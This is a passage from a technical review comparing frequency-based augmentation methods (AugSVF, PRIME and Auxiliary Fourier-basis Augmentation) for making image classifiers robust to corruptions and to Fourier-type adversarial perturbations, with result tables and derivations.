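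| AugMix (spatial and tone) | 5.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 | 7.6 | 13.8 |
| AugMix and four benchmark operations | 5.1 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| AugMix and sine waves (AugSVF) | 5.2 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 |

Sine waves alone remove a third of the baseline's error on CIFAR-10-C. Each chain in that variant adds one to three waves to the image, so blending the copies gives the original plus a faint sum of three to nine waves. The consistency loss probably accounts for part of the gain, because Soklaski and colleagues used it for all their networks.

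Sine waves help less when the other operations are more varied. On CIFAR-10-C, they lower the error by 3.6 points when added to the spatial operations but by only 1.0 point when added to the full AugMix. On CIFAR-100-C, the reductions are 3.4 and 1.5 points. The waves raise clean error slightly in every comparison, by 0.1 points for AugMix on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. They improve AugMix's calibration on all four test sets.

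The variant with four benchmark operations controls for the possibility that any additional operations would help. It adds changes to brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness, which all overlap with the test corruptions. Even so, its error on CIFAR-10-C equals AugMix's, and its calibration is worse on every test set. But on CIFAR-100-C it lowers the error by 0.8 points, about half the gain from sine waves.

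This control rules out the possibility that any extra operation would help, but it does not show that single frequencies matter. AugMix contains no noise, so the sine wave is also the only added pattern unrelated to the image, and that could explain the benefit. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix instead would separate the two explanations, but Soklaski and colleagues do not report that experiment.

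Results for individual corruptions fit either explanation. AugSVF's advantage over AugMix grows with severity, and at the highest level its error is more than ten points lower on several noise and digital corruptions (the digital group includes compression and pixelation). But AugSVF does worse than AugMix on contrast and impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels). Training with Gaussian noise also reduced accuracy on contrast, so mixing in other operations may not completely prevent that loss.

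### Resistance to single-frequency attacks

Soklaski and colleagues tested AugMix and AugSVF with waves of four strengths. Each table cell gives the mean error and then the error for the worst wave, both in per cent.

| Norm of the wave | CIFAR-10: AugMix | CIFAR-10: AugSVF | CIFAR-100: AugMix | CIFAR-100: AugSVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 38 | 6 / 8 | 39 / 69 | 27 / 29 |
| 2 | 28 / 83 | 9 / 15 | 58 / 95 | 31 / 40 |
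| 3 | 42 / 89 | 13 / 27 | 70 / 98 | 36 / 55 |
| 4 | 53 / 90 | 19 / 44 | 78 / 99 | 43 / 69 |

At norm 2 on CIFAR-10, the worst wave causes 83% error for AugMix and 15% for AugSVF. The largest calibration error under any wave of that norm also falls, from 73% to 11%. At norm 4, twice the largest norm used in training, AugMix performs at the level of random guessing, while AugSVF still classifies more than half the images correctly.

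Adding sine waves to AugMix lowers the worst-wave error at norm 2 by 68 points but the error on common corruptions by only 1 point. This is partly because AugMix has much less room to improve on corruptions. Its error there is 5.8 points above its clean error, and AugSVF reduces this excess to 4.7 points, or by about a fifth. For the worst wave, the excess falls from 78 points to 10, or by almost nine tenths. Even on this fairer scale, resistance to sine waves improves much more than resistance to common corruptions. A much better heat map is therefore weak evidence that a network will do much better on corrupted photographs.

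### What the held-out phase and strength test

Some of AugSVF's success against the attack is unsurprising, because both use sine waves. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied how much such similarity matters. They trained networks with all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations and used a separate network's feature space to measure how close the augmented images were to each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, closer augmentations clearly correlated with lower error. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C to 16.0% on the dissimilar corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C-bar, while an ordinary network's error only went from 27.0% to 27.1%.

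Mintun and colleagues also found that a network can do well on a corruption that appeared in only a tiny share of its training images. AugSVF may therefore learn to handle sine waves even though most of its augmented images contain none.

Soklaski and colleagues tried to make the attack less familiar by testing with waves at a phase they had not used in training, but this is a weak test. The appendix gives the test phase as 270 degrees, only 30 degrees from the training phase of 240. Two waves of the same frequency that far apart have a correlation of 0.87. (The main text gives 45 degrees instead, which is also close to a training phase.) The test phase may also have occurred in training, because a chain that adds a wave and then shifts the image moves the crests too. Convolutional filters also respond in much the same way wherever the crests fall. The result therefore rules out little beyond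 the possibility that the network memorised the exact position of the stripes.

Norm 4 is a better test than norm 2 because a wave of that strength is about sixteen times as strong as the average wave in a training image after blending. AugSVF's worst-wave error at norm 4 is 44%, compared with 83% for AugMix at norm 2, so the AugSVF network has learned to handle more than faint stripes. But its protection weakens as the waves get stronger, and its worst-wave error nearly triples between norms 2 and 4.

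Neither test involves new frequencies or orientations, because AugSVF's training covers the whole spectrum. If a network trained on half the frequencies also resisted waves at the other half, that would be evidence of a more general ability to ignore stripes. Training on vertical stripes and testing on diagonal ones would also test for this ability.

### The open question about other universal perturbations

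A sine wave is one kind of universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern that causes errors on many images. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether a network that resists sine waves also resists other universal perturbations with a distinctive frequency content. It may, because Tsuzuku and Sato found that the sensitive directions of convolutional networks are combinations of a few Fourier waves, and that some universal perturbations rely on these directions. But an attacker can choose the strengths and phases of many waves together to cause the most errors, whereas AugSVF trains the network on a few random waves at a time.

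Textures from computer graphics would make a good test of AugSVF. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that two of them, Gabor noise and Perlin noise, fool networks far more often than random noise does. Gabor noise tended to do more harm when its pattern was coarse, and Perlin noise when its pattern was fine. No one seems to have tested AugSVF directly on these or other universal perturbations, although the tools are available. rAI-toolbox's *Augmentations*, the documentation of a public code library, describes functions for applying AugMix, generating the sine waves and drawing heat maps.

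Later work gives partial answers for networks trained on sine waves in a different way. Vaish and colleagues found large gains on several kinds of noise, including concentric sine waves and cloudy plasma noise, but these are fixed corruptions, not attacks. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Auxiliary Frequency-basis Augmentation under adversarial attacks*, Kuiper (2024) tested Vaish and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, a standard suite of attacks reduced accuracy to 0% without sine-wave training and to 0.3% with it. Sine-wave training raised accuracy from 59% to 77% against the suite's only gradient-free attack, though Kuiper gave that attack few attempts per image.

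Sine-wave training therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can use the network's gradients. A universal perturbation is a weaker threat because one pattern has to work on many images, and whether sine-wave training protects against it is still an open question. *The Power of Many* (2025) trains networks directly on universal perturbations, combined with augmentations such as AugMix.

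Soklaski and colleagues also ask whether resistance to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably predicts resistance to corruptions made up mostly of those waves. The 2019 fog-noise experiment is a counterexample, because it lowered error under low-frequency waves but raised it under fog. More recently, Ueno and colleagues developed a training method for pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed. The method lowered the average harm from sine waves on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy on a corrupted hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They suggest that the two gains may be related, but leave a systematic Fourier analysis at the larger image size to future work.

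## PRIME: random filters, warps and colour changes

In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) randomly alter the strength of an image's waves, the positions of its pixels and its colours, whereas AugSVF adds a pattern unrelated to the image. They designed the method for common corruptions, not for sine-wave attacks. PRIME stands for "primitives of maximum entropy", and the primitives are the three kinds of random change. Of these, only random filtering is defined by its effect on frequencies, and it also brings the largest gain.

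### Few built-in assumptions

Researchers usually pick augmentations by judgement, because nobody can list every form of damage an image may suffer. Modas and colleagues instead used the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The principle is to fix the properties that the random changes must have, then choose the most spread-out distribution that has them, because any other choice would build in a further assumption. PRIME fixes an average strength σ², a level of smoothness K and, for some changes, a condition at the boundary.

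A random filter is a K×K grid of weights, constrained only so that the squared weights add up to K²σ² on average. The distribution with the highest entropy under this constraint draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Making neighbouring weights similar, or the central ones larger, would require an extra assumption.

The principle determines the shape of each distribution, but not which kinds of change to include or the values of K and σ. Modas and colleagues chose most of these values by eye, aiming for the strongest distortion that left the content recognisable. Most augmentation schemes require more such judgements than PRIME does.

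### The three families

In the formulas, r = (r₁, r₂) is a position in the image, with coordinates from 0 to 1, and x(r) is the colour there. Each family has its own K and σ.

The **spectral** family filters the image:

ω(x) = x ∗ (δ + ω′)

Here ∗ is convolution, δ is the identity filter (which leaves an image unchanged), and ω′ is the grid of random weights. The experiments use K = 3.

The **spatial** family warps the image, so that each pixel takes its colour from a nearby position:

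τ(x)(r) = x(r + τ′(r)), with τ′(r) = Σ β(i,j) · sin(πi·r₁) · sin(πj·r₂)

The sum covers all i and j with i² + j² ≤ K², and each β(i,j) has variance σ²/(i² + j²). Finer ripples thus tend to have smaller weights, which keeps the warp smooth. The sines are zero at the borders, so the edges of the image stay in place.

The **colour** family changes each pixel according to its own brightness:

γ(x)(r) = x(r) + Σₙ βₙ · sin(πn·x(r)), with n from 0 to K

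Each colour channel has its own weights βₙ, with variance σ². The sines are zero at brightness 0 and 1, so these values do not change. On ImageNet, K is 500, and the program uses 20 consecutive values of n at a time to save memory. When n is that large, two pixels whose brightness differs by one level out of 255 can change by very different amounts, so a nearly even surface ends up looking much like noise. At the maximum strength of σ = 0.05, the typical change is about 0.16 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

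### From primitives to a training image

For each training image x, the program does the following:

1. It keeps the original as x₀.
2. It makes three more copies. For each copy it makes three random choices, with equal probability, between a filter, a warp, a colour change and no change. Each time, it draws a strength from the range allowed for that family and applies the change to the result so far. This gives x₁, x₂ and x₃.
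3. It draws four random weights λ₀ to λ₃ that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely.
4. It returns the weighted average of the four images.

x_aug = λ₀·x₀ + λ₁·x₁ + λ₂·x₂ + λ₃·x₃

AugMix has the same structure, but it gives the original image an average weight of one half, compared with one quarter in PRIME. More than nine in ten PRIME images include at least one random filter, while fewer than half of AugSVF's images include a sine wave. Modas and colleagues left out added noise because the rules of most corruption benchmarks exclude it from training.

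### A random gain for every frequency

Since a filter has one gain for each frequency, filtering with wrap-around at the borders turns the Fourier coefficient S(u,v) into [1 + W(u,v)]·S(u,v), where the 1 comes from the identity filter and W from the random weights:

W(u,v) = Σₐ Σ_b ω′(a,b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

The typical size of W follows from averaging its squared magnitude, which is a double sum over pairs of weights:

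E|W(u,v)|² = Σ E[ω′(a,b) · ω′(a′,b′)] · exp(−2πi(u(a − a′) + v(b − b′))/N)

The weights are independent and have mean 0, so every pair of different weights averages to zero. Only the K² terms that pair a weight with itself remain. Their exponential factor is 1, and each contributes σ²:

E|W(u,v)|² = K²σ²

This value is the same at every frequency. The change to the image at (u,v) is W(u,v)·S(u,v), and its expected energy is K²σ²·|S(u,v)|². On average, the perturbation's frequency profile is therefore a scaled copy of the image's, so for natural images most of the perturbation's energy is at low frequencies.

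Suppose Kσ is 0.3, and an image has a coarse wave of amplitude 10 and a fine wave of amplitude 0.1. The filter typically changes each wave by 30%, which is 3 for the coarse wave and 0.03 for the fine one. White noise that changes every wave by 0.3 would change the coarse wave by only 3% but the fine one by 300%. A filter also cannot create a wave that the image lacks, whereas Fourier-basis noise can add a strong wave at a frequency where the image has almost no energy.

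The gains vary smoothly across the spectrum because nine weights determine all of them. In a 32×32 image, the random gains of two waves that differ by one cycle along an axis have a correlation of about 0.99. A 3×3 filter can therefore strengthen or weaken broad regions of the spectrum but not a single frequency. In one dimension, random weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2 give a gain of 1.3 for an even surface, 0.9 for stripes that repeat every four pixels and 0.5 for the finest stripes. This brightens the image and blurs it slightly. Reversing the signs gives gains of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5, which darkens and sharpens the image. Lopsided filters also shift the waves, because W is complex and changes their phase.

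Random filters can also weaken all the frequencies in an image together, as fog and reduced contrast do. The fog noise in the 2019 experiment, however, did not do this.

The published strength is hard to take literally. Modas and colleagues set the maximum σ at 4. With K = 3, that gives a typical gain change of 12, so the random part would overwhelm the original image and leave it hardly recognisable unless the program rescales the filter or the result. The derivation still holds for the relative sizes of the changes, which do not depend on the scale.

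The factor K² also makes larger filters harder to control. At the same σ, a 7×7 filter has more than five times the expected squared gain change of a 3×3 one. This fits the remark by Modas and colleagues that with larger filters a slight change in strength may destroy the content of an image. Albumentations, a code library for image augmentation, added the random filter in September 2026, according to its *Release 2.4.4* (2026). It avoids the problem by dividing the weights by K, which makes the strength equal to the typical gain change for filters of any size. Its documentation page, *StochasticConvolution*, gives a default strength between 0 and 1. The library offers the filter as a separate operation, without PRIME's warps and colour changes.

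### Results on corruption benchmarks

Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row comes from the method's code repository, *PRIME augmentations*, by Modas, Rade and colleagues. DeepAugment, another method in the comparison, distorts images by passing them through image-to-image networks with perturbed weights.

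| Test set | Training | Consistency loss | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Standard | no | 95.0 | 74.0 |
| | AugMix | yes | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| | PRIME | yes | 94.2 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Standard | no | 76.7 | 51.9 |
| | AugMix | yes | 78.2 | 64.9 |
| | PRIME | yes | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100-C | Standard | no | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| | AugMix | yes | 88.7 | 60.7 |
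| | DeepAugment | no | 86.3 | 67.7 |
| | PRIME | yes | 85.9 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Standard | no | 76.1 | 39.2 |
| | AugMix | yes | 77.5 | 48.3 |
| | DeepAugment | no | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| | PRIME | no | 77.0 | 55.0 |
| | PRIME | yes | 75.3 | 56.4 |

PRIME's advantage over AugMix is small on CIFAR-10-C (1.2 points) and much larger on the ImageNet benchmarks. The CIFAR-10-C figure is also uncertain, because the model in the repository reaches only 89.0%, which reduces the advantage to 0.4 points.

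The published comparison on the full ImageNet puts PRIME at a disadvantage because AugMix was trained with the consistency loss and PRIME was not. Modas and colleagues left it out to save computation. PRIME still scores 6.7 points higher than AugMix on corrupted images, with an mCE of 57.5 compared with 65.3. Adding the consistency loss to PRIME increases the lead to 8.1 points and lowers its mCE to 55.5, but reduces accuracy on clean images from 77.0% to 75.3%. The baseline for these mCE values appears to be AlexNet.

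PRIME helps most when the corruption is severe. At the highest severity on ImageNet-C, accuracy is 18.0% for standard training, 26.5% for AugMix and 37.6% for PRIME. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix is slightly ahead of PRIME at the lowest severity, but PRIME is ahead by 3.9 points at the highest.

The results for fog and contrast fit the idea that training should include multiplicative changes. Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on both, whereas PRIME raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 45% to 54% for fog and from 39% to 58% for contrast. On CIFAR-10-C, PRIME raised accuracy from 76% to 92% for contrast, but only from 89.0% to 89.8% for fog, below AugMix's 91.9%. The gains on fog are probably smaller because fog also adds a cloud pattern, which no filter can produce.

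### What each family contributes

Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with every combination of the three families, this time without the consistency loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on all of ImageNet-100-C, on each of its four corruption groups and on clean images.

| Families | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
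| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Spectral | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Spatial | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Spectral and spatial | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Spectral and colour | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Spatial and colour | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
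| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

Random filters alone gain 14.4 points over standard training, compared with 19.1 for the full set. Leaving them out of the full set reduces the gain by 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the colour changes and 1.3 for the warps. The benefits of the three families overlap, so their separate gains add up to more than the full set's gain.

Training with random filters raises accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 60.7%, even though it adds no noise. This counts against the view that augmentations work by matching the frequency profile of the test corruption, because most of the energy in the filter's perturbation is at low frequencies, while noise does most of its damage at high frequencies. The relative change at each frequency may matter more than the absolute change. A filter rescales faint fine detail by the same proportion as coarse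 shapes, so a network that relies on the exact strength of that detail will often be wrong during training. Strong filters also amplify any grain already in the photographs, which would expose the network to some noise. Training with filters that can only weaken frequencies would separate the two explanations, because such filters never amplify the grain.

The colour family raises accuracy on noise even more, to 67.4%, but leaves accuracy on weather almost unchanged. Its effect on an image resembles noise, so the result is a milder version of what Gaussian noise augmentation does. The filters improve accuracy on both, which shows that a network can become more robust to noise without losing accuracy on weather.

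### Mixing and similarity to the test corruptions

Modas and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the final step, which averages the original image with transformed copies. In their examples, these blends look like particular test corruptions. The original blended with one filtered copy resembles frost, and with two filtered copies it resembles fog. A blend with two warped copies resembles glass blur, and a blend with a colour-changed copy resembles shot noise.

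For filters alone, however, blending adds little variety. If no pixel values need clipping, the average of several filtered copies is itself a filtered copy whose random part is the weighted average of theirs:

Σ λₖ · x ∗ (δ + ω′ₖ) = x ∗ (δ + Σ λₖ·ω′ₖ)

Blending with the original thus mainly weakens the filter. Applying filters one after another does extend the range, since three 3×3 filters in a row act as one 7×7 filter. Blending matters more for warps, because averaging displaced copies blurs the image in a way no single warp can reproduce.

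Modas and colleagues measured the effect by comparing augmented images with corrupted ones in the feature space of SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels. They made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet images. For each of the 75 corrupted versions of an image (15 types at five severities), they recorded the distance to the nearest augmented version. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 when they used only the unaltered image, 20.6 for AugMix without blending and 17.5 with it. For PRIME it was 10.6 without blending and 7.7 with it. PRIME's images are therefore much closer to the test corruptions than AugMix's. Most of the difference comes from the transformations, since PRIME without blending is already closer than the full AugMix. They do not report the accuracy of networks trained without blending, which would be a more direct test.

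Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations help most against corruptions they resemble, so this closeness may make part of PRIME's lead specific to the benchmark. On the ImageNet-100 version of ImageNet-C-bar, which uses deliberately different corruptions, PRIME raises accuracy from 55.1% to 65.0%, a gain of 9.9 points, compared with 21.9 points on ImageNet-100-C. On the full ImageNet, the gains are 9.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 15.8 points on ImageNet-C. About half of the improvement carries over, and PRIME still has the highest average of the methods tested. But on ImageNet-100, PRIME lowers accuracy on the checkerboard corruption from 66% to 59%.

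### Accuracy under added sine waves

Vaish and colleagues drew Fourier heat maps for PRIME-trained networks when they later combined PRIME with sine-wave training. The original paper by Modas and colleagues has no such maps, but it includes the two ImageNet-C-bar corruptions that add waves to the image. The table gives accuracy on these two corruptions in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-100: single frequency | ImageNet-100: concentric waves | ImageNet: single frequency | ImageNet: concentric waves |
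|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| AugMix | 45 | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepAugment | 65 | 43 | 46 | 25 |
| PRIME | 67 | 53 | 42 | 27 |

PRIME roughly doubles accuracy under single-frequency noise without adding a wave to any training image. Its success is therefore harder to explain than AugSVF's by similarity between the training augmentations and the test noise. DeepAugment, which doesn't use sine waves either, does slightly better than PRIME on the full ImageNet, so broad variety in training may provide much of the resistance. These figures are averages, so they do not show how a PRIME-trained network performs under the worst single wave.

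### Strength and cost

Modas and colleagues tested whether stronger transformations reduce clean accuracy, as larger perturbation limits do in adversarial training. They multiplied all of PRIME's strengths by a factor α and trained a new network for each value. They tried 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10, and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. As α increases from very small values, corruption accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls. Corruption accuracy peaks at an α of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both accuracies decline slightly. The original strengths, which were chosen by eye, suit ImageNet-100 well but are about five times too large for CIFAR-10, at least in these short runs of 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

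Training with PRIME takes 1.27 times as long as standard training on ImageNet-100, and training with AugMix takes 1.20 times as long. These figures presumably leave out the time needed to compute the consistency loss. Augmenting the images once, before training, saves the time spent transforming them at every pass. With four stored PRIME versions of each image, accuracy was 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.2% on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 89.3% and 68.8% with new versions at every pass.

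### Filters chosen to cause errors

PRIME trains on random filters, but an attacker can search for a harmful one. *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) introduces such an attack, MUFIA. It divides the brightness channel of an image into square blocks, splits each block into cosine waves, and multiplies each wave by its own factor, which is the same in every block. Over 100 steps, the attack uses the network's gradients to adjust these factors to make the network's output point away from the correct label. A penalty keeps the wave strengths similar to those of the original image.

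On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a PRIME-trained network's accuracy from 93.1% on clean images to 2.3%, and on ImageNet from 75.3% to 0.45%. With AugMix, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.44% on ImageNet. The two exceptions were an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, which kept 39% on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer, which kept 7% on ImageNet. The attack visibly changes the images, mostly by blurring them or altering their brightness. By a standard measure of perceptual distance, these changes are somewhat larger than the average common corruption but much smaller than the largest.

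The MUFIA result shows that robustness to random filters does not extend to worst-case filters with far more freedom, much as sine-wave training failed against gradient-based attacks in Kuiper's tests. It does not establish Machiraju and colleagues' broader conclusion that augmentation methods may not generalise well to new corruptions in realistic scenarios. MUFIA fits 1,024 separate factors to each image on CIFAR-10 and 3,136 on ImageNet, whereas realistic corruptions such as lens blur or dim light do not adapt to a network's weaknesses. Random 3×3 filters also have smooth gains, so PRIME's training never includes the uneven gains that MUFIA can use. Limiting the attack to 3×3 filters would show whether PRIME protects a network against the worst filters of the kind it trained on.

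Machiraju and colleagues also use the harmful filters to infer which frequencies a network depends on. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the typical filter against the PRIME and AugMix networks changed high frequencies far more than low ones, which they interpret as a bias towards high frequencies. But the penalty favours this outcome for any network, because low frequencies hold most of an image's energy and changing them increases the penalty more. Comparing networks under the same penalty is more informative. The attack on the pruned ensemble also had to change low frequencies considerably and still succeeded less often, so the PRIME network probably depends more on high frequencies than the ensemble.

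## Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish and colleagues introduced Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), which adds undiluted sine waves to a copy of every training image. AugSVF blends its waves into other images until they are faint, and PRIME adds none. AFA's wave-covered copies look so unlike photographs that they can disrupt training, so AFA passes them through some separate layers. The network also trains on a second copy without waves, which can be augmented with any other method, such as AugMix or PRIME.

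### Three waves per image

For each colour channel, the training program draws a frequency f between 1 and the image width M, and a direction ω between 0 and 180 degrees. Every value in these ranges is equally likely. The program then computes the wave

A(u,v) = R · sin(2πf·(u·cos ω + v·sin ω − π/4))

where u and v are the coordinates of a pixel and R scales the wave to a norm of 1. It multiplies the wave by a random strength σ, adds it to the channel x and clips the result to the permitted range:

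xᵃ = clip(x + σ·A)

Each wave's strength follows an exponential distribution, so stronger waves are rarer, but there is no maximum. The released code's documentation, as copied in the online software directory Ecosyste.ms (*Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation*), lists a mean strength of 10 for ImageNet. On a 224×224 image, a wave of norm 10 has a peak of 0.063, or 16 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 3 levels in the AugSVF example. With this mean, about a fifth of the waves are stronger than the norm of 15.7 that Yin and colleagues used for their ImageNet heat maps, and about half of the images contain such a wave in at least one channel.

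Vaish and colleagues found that the results depend little on the mean strength, though values of 10 to 15 gave the largest gains in robustness. They do not state the mean they used for CIFAR, where a wave of norm 10 would have a peak of 0.44 and hide much of the image.

Because AFA gives each channel its own frequency and direction, its patterns are coloured. It practically never trains on plain grey stripes, which Soklaski and colleagues found more harmful than coloured ones at high frequencies. The spectrum also contains about ten times as many distinct waves near 100 cycles as near 10, but AFA samples both groups equally often, so it trains on each coarse wave more often than on each fine one.

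### Waves too fine for the pixel grid

An image M pixels wide can show at most M/2 cycles along either axis, yet AFA draws frequencies up to M. Whether this matters depends on the units of u and v, which neither the paper nor the code's documentation gives. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image, f is the number of cycles per image. At pixel n, a wave along one axis with M − k cycles then has the value

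sin(2π(M − k)·n/M) = −sin(2πk·n/M)

On a 32-pixel image, stripes with 30 cycles are therefore identical to stripes with 2 cycles, except that light and dark are swapped. This change of frequency is called aliasing. A slanted wave aliases if f·|cos ω| or f·|sin ω| exceeds M/2, which would happen in about 44% of draws. If the code instead scales the coordinates so that f = M gives the finest visible stripes, no wave along an axis aliases.

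Aliasing would do AFA little harm, because an aliased wave is still a single sine wave, at a different frequency from the one drawn. But it could spoil experiments that restrict the range of f. Kuiper proposes comparing networks trained on frequencies from 1 to 25 with networks trained on 25 upwards. If f counts cycles per image, waves in the second group that run along the axes of a 32-pixel image would appear with no more than 7 cycles, so the training meant to cover high frequencies would include some of the coarsest stripes.

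Vaish and colleagues also prove that AFA alters only one frequency and orientation per channel, but they treat the wave as infinite. Nearly all of AFA's waves complete a fractional number of cycles across the image, so some of their energy spreads to neighbouring frequencies.

### Separate normalisation and a two-term loss

Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation to keep the outputs of their layers in a stable range. For each channel of a layer, it turns an output z into

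z′ = γ · (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and β. During testing, the network uses running averages from training instead. Strong stripes change these statistics, so those computed from a mixture of striped and ordinary images suit neither type of image.

AFA therefore keeps two complete sets of normalisation values. The copy without waves goes through the main set and the striped copy through the auxiliary set, but both pass through the same convolutional filters. The training loss is

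L = ½ · [CE(p, y) + CE(pᵃ, y)]

where p and pᵃ are the network's predictions for the two copies and y is the correct label. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The network thus has to classify the striped image correctly, whereas AugMix never compares its augmented copies with the label.

At test time, the network uses only the main set of batch statistics, even for an image with stripes. These statistics were computed without striped images, so any protection must come from the filters, which were trained on both copies. Transformers usually normalise each image separately and store no batch statistics, so for them AFA adds only the second loss term.

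AFA passes every image through the network twice, so it takes twice the computation and 1.62 times the memory of standard training. AugMix with its consistency loss takes three times the computation and 2.66 times the memory.

### Results on corrupted images

Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT), which applies convolutions before its transformer layers, on ImageNet. They combined AFA with AugMix, PRIME and TrivialAugment, which makes one random visual change to each image. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without AFA, then with it.

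| Network | Other augmentation | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 | 39.9 → 47.6 | 41.2 → 46.2 |
| | AugMix | 74.7 → 75.6 | 43.4 → 50.6 | 44.6 → 51.8 | 41.9 → 47.6 |
| | PRIME | 72.1 → 74.5 | 49.2 → 53.9 | 46.4 → 54.2 | 47.2 → 50.2 |
| | TrivialAugment | 75.9 → 76.6 | 43.4 → 50.3 | 41.8 → 49.7 | 44.7 → 49.6 |
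| CCT | none | 76.4 → 76.9 | 43.9 → 51.9 | 50.3 → 58.5 | 43.4 → 50.7 |
| | AugMix | 76.1 → 77.4 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 52.2 → 60.8 | 45.3 → 51.8 |
| | PRIME | 73.6 → 76.6 | 54.1 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 50.7 → 54.5 |
| | TrivialAugment | 77.1 → 76.9 | 50.2 → 56.0 | 54.1 → 59.1 | 49.3 → 53.1 |

AFA raises accuracy on all three corruption benchmarks in every comparison and lowers clean accuracy in only one. AFA alone reduces the ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 68.0, and combining it with PRIME reduces it to 59.2. The gains are larger at high severities. The smaller ResNet-18 benefits less from AFA alone, gaining 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and losing 0.7 points on clean images.

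Some of the improvement extends beyond corruptions. For a ResNet-50 trained without other augmentations, AFA raises accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. It also lowers the rate at which the predicted label flips from 58.0 to 48.0, on the benchmark's scale, on ImageNet-P, which consists of image sequences with small successive changes.

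AFA has a larger effect on the small CIFAR images. It raises a ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.7% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.3% to 62.5% on CIFAR-100-C. This removes 55% of the error on CIFAR-10-C, whereas the sine-wave-only variant in the AugSVF experiments removed a third. The two sets of experiments use different networks and losses, so the comparison does not show which feature of AFA accounts for the larger gain. AFA also improves transformers on CIFAR-10-C, raising CCT from 80.5% to 88.1% and ViT-Lite, a small vision transformer, from 76.0% to 86.7%.

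Most of this gain disappears when the network already trains with PRIME. On CIFAR-10-C, AFA adds 0.8 points to PRIME for both the ResNet-18 and CCT. On CIFAR-100-C, it adds 2.3 points for the ResNet-18 and nothing for CCT. AugSVF's sine waves also helped less alongside more varied augmentations.

### Overlap with ImageNet-C-bar

Two of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are sine-wave patterns, so part of AFA's gain there may come from training on similar patterns. The overlap is only partial, since AFA's stripes are straight and coloured, while those in the benchmark are grey or concentric.

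Averaged over the four ResNet-50 rows, AFA gains 7.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar, 6.5 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on ImageNet-3DCC. For CCT, the average gains are 7.1, 6.9 and 5.4 points. The gain on ImageNet-3DCC is about three quarters of the gain on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC includes some noise, but most of its corruptions do not resemble added stripes, so AFA's benefit does not come only from overlap between its augmentations and the test corruptions.

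The overlap could still explain the extra gain on ImageNet-C-bar. With PRIME, AFA gains 7.8 points there and 3.0 on ImageNet-3DCC. If the eight other corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar also improved by 3.0 points, the two sine-wave corruptions would have to improve by 27 points each to produce the reported average. That is plausible, because PRIME's own published network reaches only 42% and 27% accuracy on them. Without PRIME, the same calculation gives 18.5 points each.

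Vaish and colleagues report especially clear improvements on both sine-wave corruptions, as well as on Gaussian, shot, impulse and camera sensor noise. They plot the error for each corruption but do not give averages without the two overlapping sine-wave corruptions, which would show how much the overlap contributes.

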